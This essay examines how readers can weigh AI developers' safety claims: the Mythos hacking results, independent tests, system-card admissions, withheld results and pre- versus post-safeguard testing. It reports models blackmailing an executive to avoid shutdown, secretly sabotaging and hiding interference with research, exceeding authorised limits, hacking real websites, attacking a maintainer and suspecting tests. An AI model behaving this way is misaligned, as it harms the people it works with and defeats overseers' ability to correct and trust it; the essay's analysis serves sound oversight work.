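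The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws wasn't new. GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws researchers gave it in 2024, and Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown ones. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a standard cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress.

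Whether the progress was incremental depends on the test. On Newport's benchmark, the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. On the Firefox test, successes rose from 2 to 181. A month later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was a main reason for restricting it. Newport's comparison of how many flaws each model found doesn't measure that ability.

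### The replies to the charge of marketing

Anthropic's defenders replied that withholding its best model cost it revenue. The company must have lost some, since many customers would have paid for the model, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much. The loss would be small if Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve those customers or still had work to do on the model.

Defenders also point out that people with nothing to sell give similar warnings. AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that fears of human extinction from AI go back decades, well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He conceded that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Some employees have given up money to speak freely, and one was prepared to lose millions of dollars in OpenAI shares.

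This is good evidence that the general worry is not a sales tactic. It has little bearing on whether Mythos Preview could break into a browser in April 2026, because Krueger and the former employees hadn't tested the model. A company can exaggerate claims about its own product even when the underlying fear is sincere and widely shared.

### What outsiders could confirm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tested whether Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. A simulated network also differs from a company whose staff are watching for intruders. But AISI had no model to sell, and it found that Mythos Preview could complete a long attack.

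Anthropic's claim was therefore self-serving and, on this point, true. In the earlier example, an alarming report from a developer that overstated the danger after one in five clean tests could raise a reader's credence that the model was dangerous only from 20% to 44%. If an independent tester then got a result five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, that credence would rise to 80%.

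AISI did not check the thousands of flaws, and the outside evidence on this point seemed to favour the sceptics. Newport reported that security researcher Stanislav Fort had tested eight small, cheap models on a FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had publicised, and that all eight found it. The head of Hugging Face reported something similar, but a reader commented under Newport's post that the two reports described the same experiment, by Fort's company AISLE.

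The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that it had shown the models the faulty function directly, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas a real search starts from a whole codebase. AISLE argued that good software around a model would narrow the search in much the same way. Anthropic's set-up did some of this. It ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws and assigned each copy of the model a different file. But a file is much more to search than a function, and Anthropic's instructions didn't hint at the answer. A model that called every function faulty would also have caught this flaw, so AISLE's result means little without a test on code without flaws.

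If small models can find these flaws, Anthropic's product is less special than it sounded, but the public is in more danger because anyone can download such models. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on Anthropic's claims for its product than on its warning about the danger.

### The release in June

In June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. The public got Fable 5, which had safeguards, and vetted partners got Mythos 5, which lacked some of them. Marcus called this a routine of "scare, hype, release" and traced it to the GPT-2 announcement, noting that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had worked on that announcement before moving to Anthropic. He wrote that Mythos was suddenly "no longer too dangerous to release" and that anyone could buy it.

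That was wrong about Mythos 5, which the public could not buy. It also left out Anthropic's April statement that it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Sincere and strategic developers would both follow that plan. But Marcus was right to notice the speed, because two months is not long to build and test safeguards against a danger that had led Anthropic to restrict a model to a few dozen organisations. Outsiders also had to rely mostly on Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards worked.

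Days after the release, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the models, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on 12 June (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026).

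The government may have had its own reasons for acting, but a company that calls its product a national security concern makes such an order easier to justify. If the warnings did contribute, Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales partly because of them. Anthropic probably didn't foresee this in April, so the loss is poor evidence that it was sincere then. But the loss gives developers a reason to be careful with their next warning, which should make exaggerating danger for gain somewhat less attractive.

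### Alarms about disobedience

A customer may want a model that can break into computers, if only to test their own, but few customers want one that ignores instructions, hides its mistakes or threatens its user. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes exceeded what users had authorised, it was describing a defect. Developers have less to gain by overstating disobedience than by overstating capability, so readers have more reason to believe alarms about disobedience, other things being equal.

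Developers sometimes have reason to overstate danger. A story about a model that schemes to save itself can make the model seem more like a mind, and so more advanced than its competitors. Publishing unflattering results can also help a company that markets itself as more candid than others. And a developer loses little by reporting misbehaviour in a rival's model or in one it has already replaced.

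### Artificial test scenarios

Developers can also raise false alarms unintentionally, by building a test so artificial that readers mistake what it measures. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

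Anthropic had deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. A small addition to the instructions also raised the blackmail rate of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from zero to 12% of runs. When the model faced neither a threat nor a conflict over its goals, the researchers saw no blackmail.

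The 96% blackmail rate comes from a situation designed to leave the model few other options, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail a real employer. Anthropic explained this and wrote that it knew of no real cases, but a reader who saw only the number could easily have taken it for a prediction.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that studies of whether AI models scheme repeat the mistakes of attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read human traits into their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

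The criticism about anecdotes is only partly fair to the blackmail study, which had a comparison condition and reported rates for every model. The criticism about human traits is stronger. Anthropic wrote that the model's strategy "emerged entirely from its own reasoning about its goals", but in that demonstration the researchers had assigned the goal and arranged the obstacles. However, when Claude was asked to judge whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more often in the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was merely acting out an obvious story.

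*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues, has more caveats. The researchers gave models a research job that included an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200.

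In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output also mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test made a difference. The researchers had deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures, and had refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warned that another model's low rate might only mean that they hadn't found a scenario in which it would fail. They published all 240 transcripts, so a sceptic can look for the anecdotal reasoning that Summerfield and colleagues complained about.

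Behaviour seen in a contrived scenario can still turn up later in real use. Lynch and colleagues describe an incident in which a volunteer who maintains open-source software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One incident doesn't make the 96% figure a forecast, but it makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as a product of the test.

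### Telling sincere alarm from strategic alarm

A sincere warning and a strategic one can use the same words, so a reader has to look for conduct that would hurt a company that didn't believe its own warning. One example is making specific claims, because others can show if they are false. Another is losses the company has actually suffered, if it could foresee them. The most demanding test is whether the company keeps issuing warnings and keeps its restrictions in place after they start to drive customers away.

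| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, checkable claims | Few; mostly a list of possible misuses | Many, including named flaws, hashes and attack success rates |
| Costs borne | Little, since OpenAI had no such product on sale | Two months without a general release; amount unknown |
| Warnings that continued | OpenAI later called the worry misplaced | Anthropic still restricted the less guarded version in November |

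Mythos Preview does better on all three, though the last entry is weaker than it looks because Anthropic sells restricted access, and vetted customers may value it more when others can't have it. A harder test would come if a competitor offered the same hacking ability with fewer restrictions and began taking those customers. If Anthropic then kept its restrictions and continued to publish the results that justified them, readers would have a much better reason to think it meant its April warning.

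## How should a reader treat mixed reports and missing results?

Developers rarely publish a warning by itself. Their system cards mix admissions with reassurances, sometimes in one sentence, and omit some results. A reader has to decide whether the admissions make the reassurances more believable, and how to interpret the missing results.

### Whom each claim serves

Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and its opening summary contains claims of both kinds. Six of them are sorted below by whether they help or hurt the company.

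| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Effect on Anthropic | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities | Hurts a little | Earlier models already had this label and the safeguards that go with it |
| It lacks CB-2 capabilities | Helps | Crossing CB-2 would be new |
| Internal measures show no sustained doubling of research speed due to AI | Helps | A doubling would cross another threshold |
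| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" | Mostly helps | The rating is reassuring, but it was "very low" in July |
| It refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, without the extra safeguards used in the product | Hurts | It is embarrassing, though it triggers nothing |
| Its cyber safeguards temporarily have a wider margin against jailbreaks | Hurts | They block more legitimate work |

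Anthropic risked little by making most of the claims that reflect badly on it. Some customers would even prefer a model with the reported refusal result, because Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks (those useful to attackers and defenders alike) at the highest rate of the models compared. A model that goes along with nearly everything will score well on helping with those tasks but badly on refusals. The wider margin is the exception, because paying customers will notice it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

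The reassurances are concentrated where an alarming result would have had new consequences. A strategic developer would write the card this way, but an honest one with this model might too. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in its view, disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. If that is right, the company had nothing more alarming to report. A reader can sort the claims to decide which ones to check, but the sorting can't by itself show that any of them is false.

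Anthropic also used some of its safety results to sell the model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists safety among the improvements customers can expect, and reports the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. Help Net Security reports that in one evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get round its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that every attempt was low-severity and that the model had reported each one itself.

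Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports that Anthropic saw signs that the model often suspects it is being tested. This admission counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but the model's suspicion is a reason to trust the 85% figure less. The second point matters much more to anyone who wants to know how the model will behave.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, which explains the "low" rating. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities (abilities to do harm unnoticed) than it believes. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about this. The blogger complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections without changing its conclusions. Anthropic did make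 some allowance, settling on "low" when its individual claims pointed to "very low". Readers who credit the company for disclosing a limitation should also take that limitation into account when judging its conclusions.

### Does candour in one place count elsewhere?

In *Williamson*, Justice O'Connor held that a damaging remark shows nothing about the reliability of the remark next to it. On that view, Anthropic's admission about CB-1 is no reason to believe its reassurance about CB-2, so a reader should judge the two claims separately.

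thezvi's reaction to the *Risk Report* shows the appeal of the opposite view. The report runs to 186 pages, and the blogger had at first been sceptical that it would contain much. It turned out to describe several of Anthropic's own mistakes. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. thezvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to disclose them all, and so came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic. The better opinion depended on a condition: that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

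O'Connor was deciding what a jury could hear of one man's account of a single crime, but a developer publishes many findings over several years, so readers have some chance to learn how candidly it reports. They can reasonably let an admission affect how far they believe its other claims, though perhaps less than they expect.

### What one admission is worth

The earlier test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% credence that a model is dangerous. The developer never overstates, but the reader thinks it is equally likely to be honest or to conceal half its alarms. After a reassurance, the reader's credence in danger should fall to 11.0%. It would be 7.3% if the reader knew the developer was honest, and 14.3% if the reader knew it concealed half its alarms.

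Now suppose the developer has already admitted to a separate danger, for which the same odds applied. An honest developer raises an alarm about 18% of models and a concealing one about 9%, so the admission is twice as likely to come from an honest developer. It raises the chance of honesty from a half to two thirds. Credence after the reassurance is then:

P(danger | reassurance) = 0.2 × (⅔ × 0.30 + ⅓ × 0.65) ÷ [0.2 × (⅔ × 0.30 + ⅓ × 0.65) + 0.8 × (⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.975)] = 9.8%

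An honest developer would have a 0.30 chance of reassuring the public about a dangerous model and a 0.95 chance of doing so about a harmless one. For a concealing developer, the chances would be 0.65 and 0.975.

So the admission lowers the reader's credence in danger by only 1.2 percentage points. A second separate admission would lower it to 8.8% and a third to 8.2%, but no number of admissions could lower it below 7.3%, the figure for a reader certain of the developer's honesty. Admissions are evidence about the developer, but much of the doubt about a reassurance comes from the test, which misses 30% of dangerous models even when an honest developer runs it.

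An admission should reassure a reader more if they suspected the developer of something worse. Suppose the alternative to an honest developer were one that conceals nine alarms in ten. The reader's credence that there is a problem, after a reassuring result, would then start at 13.7%. An admission would be ten times as likely to come from the honest developer, and would lower that credence to 8.6%. People who are impressed by candour may have this kind of alternative in mind, in which case their reaction is justified.

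A report that admits no dangers in a powerful model is also slightly suspicious. Suppose a developer reports on ten dangers and reassures the public about every one. A developer that conceals bad results produces such a clean record more often than an honest one, so the chance that this developer is honest falls from 50% to 26%. After one more reassurance, the reader should now put the chance of danger at 12.6%, higher than without the clean record. The clean record is much weaker evidence of concealment for a reader who thought all ten dangers unlikely to begin with.

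### When developers admit things to buy trust

The calculation assumed that the concealing developer hides alarms at random. A shrewder one would hide the alarms that would damage it badly and publish those that would damage it little. It would then admit to a less damaging danger exactly as often as an honest developer does, so the admission would not help a reader tell the two apart. The probability that the developer is honest would stay at one half, and the reader's credence would stay at 11.0%.

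The problem can get worse if the shrewd developer knows that readers reward candour, because it may then look for small faults to confess. Suppose it makes minor admissions 1.5 times as often as an honest developer. A single admission then lowers the chance that the developer is honest from 50% to 40%, and a reader's credence in danger after a reassurance rises to 11.7%. The admissions would still be true, but readers would be wrong to trust the developer more because of them.

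An admission is therefore better evidence of candor if a developer that hides problems would not have made it. The CB-1 label on Opus 5.5 is weak evidence, because almost any developer in Anthropic's position would have repeated a label it had given a similar model three weeks before. The admissions of internal mistakes in the *Risk Report* are stronger evidence. Outsiders would probably not have found out about most of the mistakes, and a story about unmonitored agents is unwelcome at a company that promotes itself as careful about safety.

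### The outside check behind one sentence

Anthropic supported its statement about research speed by saying that external testing had produced consistent findings. A reader might take this as confirmation from someone with no stake in the result.

METR (2026) published the terms on which it tested Opus 5.5. It was unpaid, had access to the model for 10 business days, and used five tasks. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final version. METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, and that the summary did not assess the model's alignment. Its findings could be consistent with Anthropic's judgement without confirming it.

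Anthropic's statement that there was no sustained doubling also left room for a large speedup short of that threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the Opus 5.5 card included an estimate that AI was speeding up research by at least 1.5 times. The statement and the estimate can both be true, but the estimate sounds much less reassuring.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in its larger November investigation that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values above and below Anthropic's threshold.

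This doesn't prove that the September card was wrong. METR's figure draws on unreleased models, one of which finished training in September or October. Anthropic's threshold also covers only the acceleration that AI causes, and METR attributed most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI. If AI caused just over half of the extra progress, it alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.45. But in a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

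The card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 denied a doubling. The blogger thezvi disputed this, noting that 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data gave an acceleration of 2 or more. The day after the release, thezvi reports, Anthropic gave a different answer in an update to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It wrote there that it had determined that it met the threshold for AI research.

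The two statements are compatible, because the threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the acceleration, and the company based its determination on what it expects from future models. But someone who read only the card would have come away reassured, and someone who read only the S-1 would not. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face expensive lawsuits, so it has a strong reason to mention anything that might later look like a hidden risk. That makes the S-1 a useful place to look for admissions. (It may also make them cheaper, since companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves.)

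thezvi also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened parts of Mythos 5.2 to keep it under the threshold, since METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research. That would be a serious charge if there were more evidence for it. Developers change models before release for many reasons.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

A result that a developer hasn't published is harder to interpret than a mixed report. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under some conditions, a seller who can't lie is also unable to hide anything.

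Suppose every developer runs a test that scores its model's danger from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Each developer can publish its true score or say nothing, and wants readers to think the danger is low. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer with a score below 50 will publish, since its true score is lower than the one readers assume. The developers that stay silent then have scores from 50 to 100, with an average of 75. Once readers realise this, developers with scores between 50 and 75 want to publish too, and the average among those still silent rises to 87.5.

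The process continues until nearly everyone has published, and readers assume the worst of anyone who hasn't. Economists call this unravelling. It requires only a rule against lying and readers who notice missing results, not a law compelling publication.

Missing results are still a concern with AI, because two of the argument's assumptions fail often enough that it doesn't hold. If it did, readers would treat an unpublished test as a failed one, and developers would publish everything but their very worst results.

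### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Readers can be suspicious of a missing result only if they know the developer ran the test. Otherwise, a developer that withholds a bad result can look like one that never ran the test.

The earlier example shows how well this works. Suppose a developer publishes every clean result and withholds every alarming one. If readers know only what share of models it tests, the probability they should give to a model being dangerous when the developer has published nothing about it is as follows.

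| Share of models tested | Credence in danger after silence |
|---|---|
| All | 78% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 10% | 21% |

When the developer tests half its models, 590 out of 1,000 will have no published result. The developer never tested 500 of these, of which 100 are dangerous. The other 90 had alarming results that it withheld, and 70 of those results were correct. So 170 of the 590 are dangerous, which is 29%. By withholding an alarming result, a developer can therefore keep readers' credence in danger at 29% instead of 78% without saying anything false.

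One remedy is to require developers to list the tests they have run, even when they withhold the results. Readers would then raise their estimate from 20% to 78% if a listed test had no published result, and leave it at 20% if no test had been run. The list would also give a developer worried about the result a reason not to run the test, so it works best if developers are also required to test.

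### When publishing is expensive

The other assumption is that publishing has no downside. An AI developer can have good reasons to withhold a result, for example because the details would help attackers or rivals.

In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as a 10-point rise in its model's apparent danger. Developers with scores up to 80 will still publish. The rest stay silent, and readers correctly assume that their scores average 90. If publishing hurts as much as a 30-point rise, everyone above 40 stays silent and the average drops to 70. Silence is still a bad sign, but readers can't distinguish a model that scores 45 from one that scores 100, so the safer models in the silent group look worse than they are. At 50 points, nobody publishes, and readers learn nothing from silence.

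A developer with something to hide will claim that publishing its results would do serious harm. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because the evidence is in the material the developer wants to withhold.

METR's November investigation shows one way to partly address the problem of missing results. Under its agreement with Anthropic, described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

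Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

His reason is plausible, but a company with embarrassing evidence would give the same one. This case is still better than ordinary silence because readers know roughly what is missing and that someone outside the company has seen it. METR's conclusions were also unwelcome to Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, which suggests that the company was not using the redactions to bury the main finding. Readers still can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion from the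 evidence, and METR itself wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. thezvi points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue.

### Disclosure after incidents

The unravelling argument is harder to sustain for incidents than for scheduled evaluations. Readers expect a system card on the day a model is released, but they have no date by which to expect an incident report, so they don't notice when one is missing.

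In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. By thezvi's account, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to do a large review of old records.

Until that review, Anthropic was silent because it didn't know about the break-ins, so anyone who took its silence to mean that all was well, or that it was covering something up, would have been wrong. The disclosure is evidence of the company's sincerity, since it went looking and then published what it found. It's harder to say how strong that evidence is, because after OpenAI's incident people were already asking whether other developers had the same problem, and the owners of the websites might have discovered the break-ins themselves. The three cases also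 count against one of Anthropic's reassurances. Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low partly because its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, and thezvi asks why readers should believe this when the company had missed the break-ins.

Google confirmed an incident in 2026 only after a press report. A company has little to lose by confirming an incident at that point, because most of the damage has been done and a denial might be worse. The confirmation is good evidence that the incident happened but almost no evidence that Google would have volunteered it. Before the report, outsiders saw nothing wrong even though the incident had already happened, so readers should be a bit less reassured by Google's silence about other matters.

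OpenAI delayed telling Australia about an incident. A delay is harder to interpret than a refusal. Honest companies need time to work out what happened, and an early account full of mistakes can do harm, but a company hoping the problem will go away would also be slow to report it. Outsiders don't know during the delay that there is anything to report, so they can judge it only afterwards, when they learn the date the company found out. If, say, honest companies took longer than a month one time in ten and evasive ones seven times in ten, a delay of more than a month would multiply the odds that a company was being evasive by seven. A fixed reporting deadline would make honest and evasive companies easier to tell apart, since an honest company would have much less reason to be late.

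In each case, a reader needs to know what the company knew, when it knew it, and who else was about to find out. An admission can deserve less credit if a journalist had already contacted the company about the problem.

### Results before and after safeguards

Some missing results are easier to spot because they belong to a pair, and the developer has published only the other one. Testing a model before adding safeguards measures what the model can do, while testing it afterwards measures what an ordinary user can get out of it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish both results.

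Suppose two models each complete 3% of a set of dangerous tasks in the form that customers use. Without safeguards, the first would complete 60% and the second would still complete only 3%. A developer that published only the test with safeguards would report the same reassuring figure for both. But the first model would complete 20 times as many of the tasks if someone found a way round its safeguards, or stole the model and removed them.

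Bowen and colleagues describe four combinations:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Low risk, probably even if anyone can download the model | Possibly safe to release, but later models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | Possibly safe to offer through a controlled service, but not for download | Stronger safeguards needed before any release |

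A reader who sees only the capability test or only the refusal test can't tell which of two combinations of capability and safeguards the model has. The capability test usually produces the alarming result, and a company would rather advertise the refusal test. But omitting the refusal test can mislead too. A model with a frightening capability score might have safeguards that work well, and weak safeguards on a harmless model are a warning that its more capable successor may be dangerous.

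Bowen and colleagues reviewed what developers were publishing in early 2025 and found that few gave dangerous capability results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI published both for its o1 model, on the same tasks. Google tested only the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, although customers could further train the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models but did not publish results with safeguards or report how often the low-refusal version still refused. Meta gave one sentence about weapons for Llama 3.1 and didn't specify which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no dangerous capability results.

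Outside testers mostly had access only to the version with safeguards. That weakens their reassurances, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

Publishing results both with and without safeguards can be difficult. A developer may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so it might have to make a version without safeguards specially. Publishing exactly how much the safeguards hold back could also interest attackers. In such cases, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish at least whether a model passed a threshold, and give the details to a government body. Even having both results has limits, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

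Anthropic's reporting has improved since then, but in the Opus 5.5 card, "before safeguards" can mean before the safety training or only before the extra safeguards (the filters around the finished model). For simulated influence campaigns, Anthropic tested a version with reduced safety training, which was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. For malicious requests to the model as an agent, it tested the normal model without the extra safeguards used in the product, so the low refusal rate reflects the safety training alone. Its statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak is about those extra safeguards. To see what each layer of protection contributes, a reader would need results for the same test at every stage.
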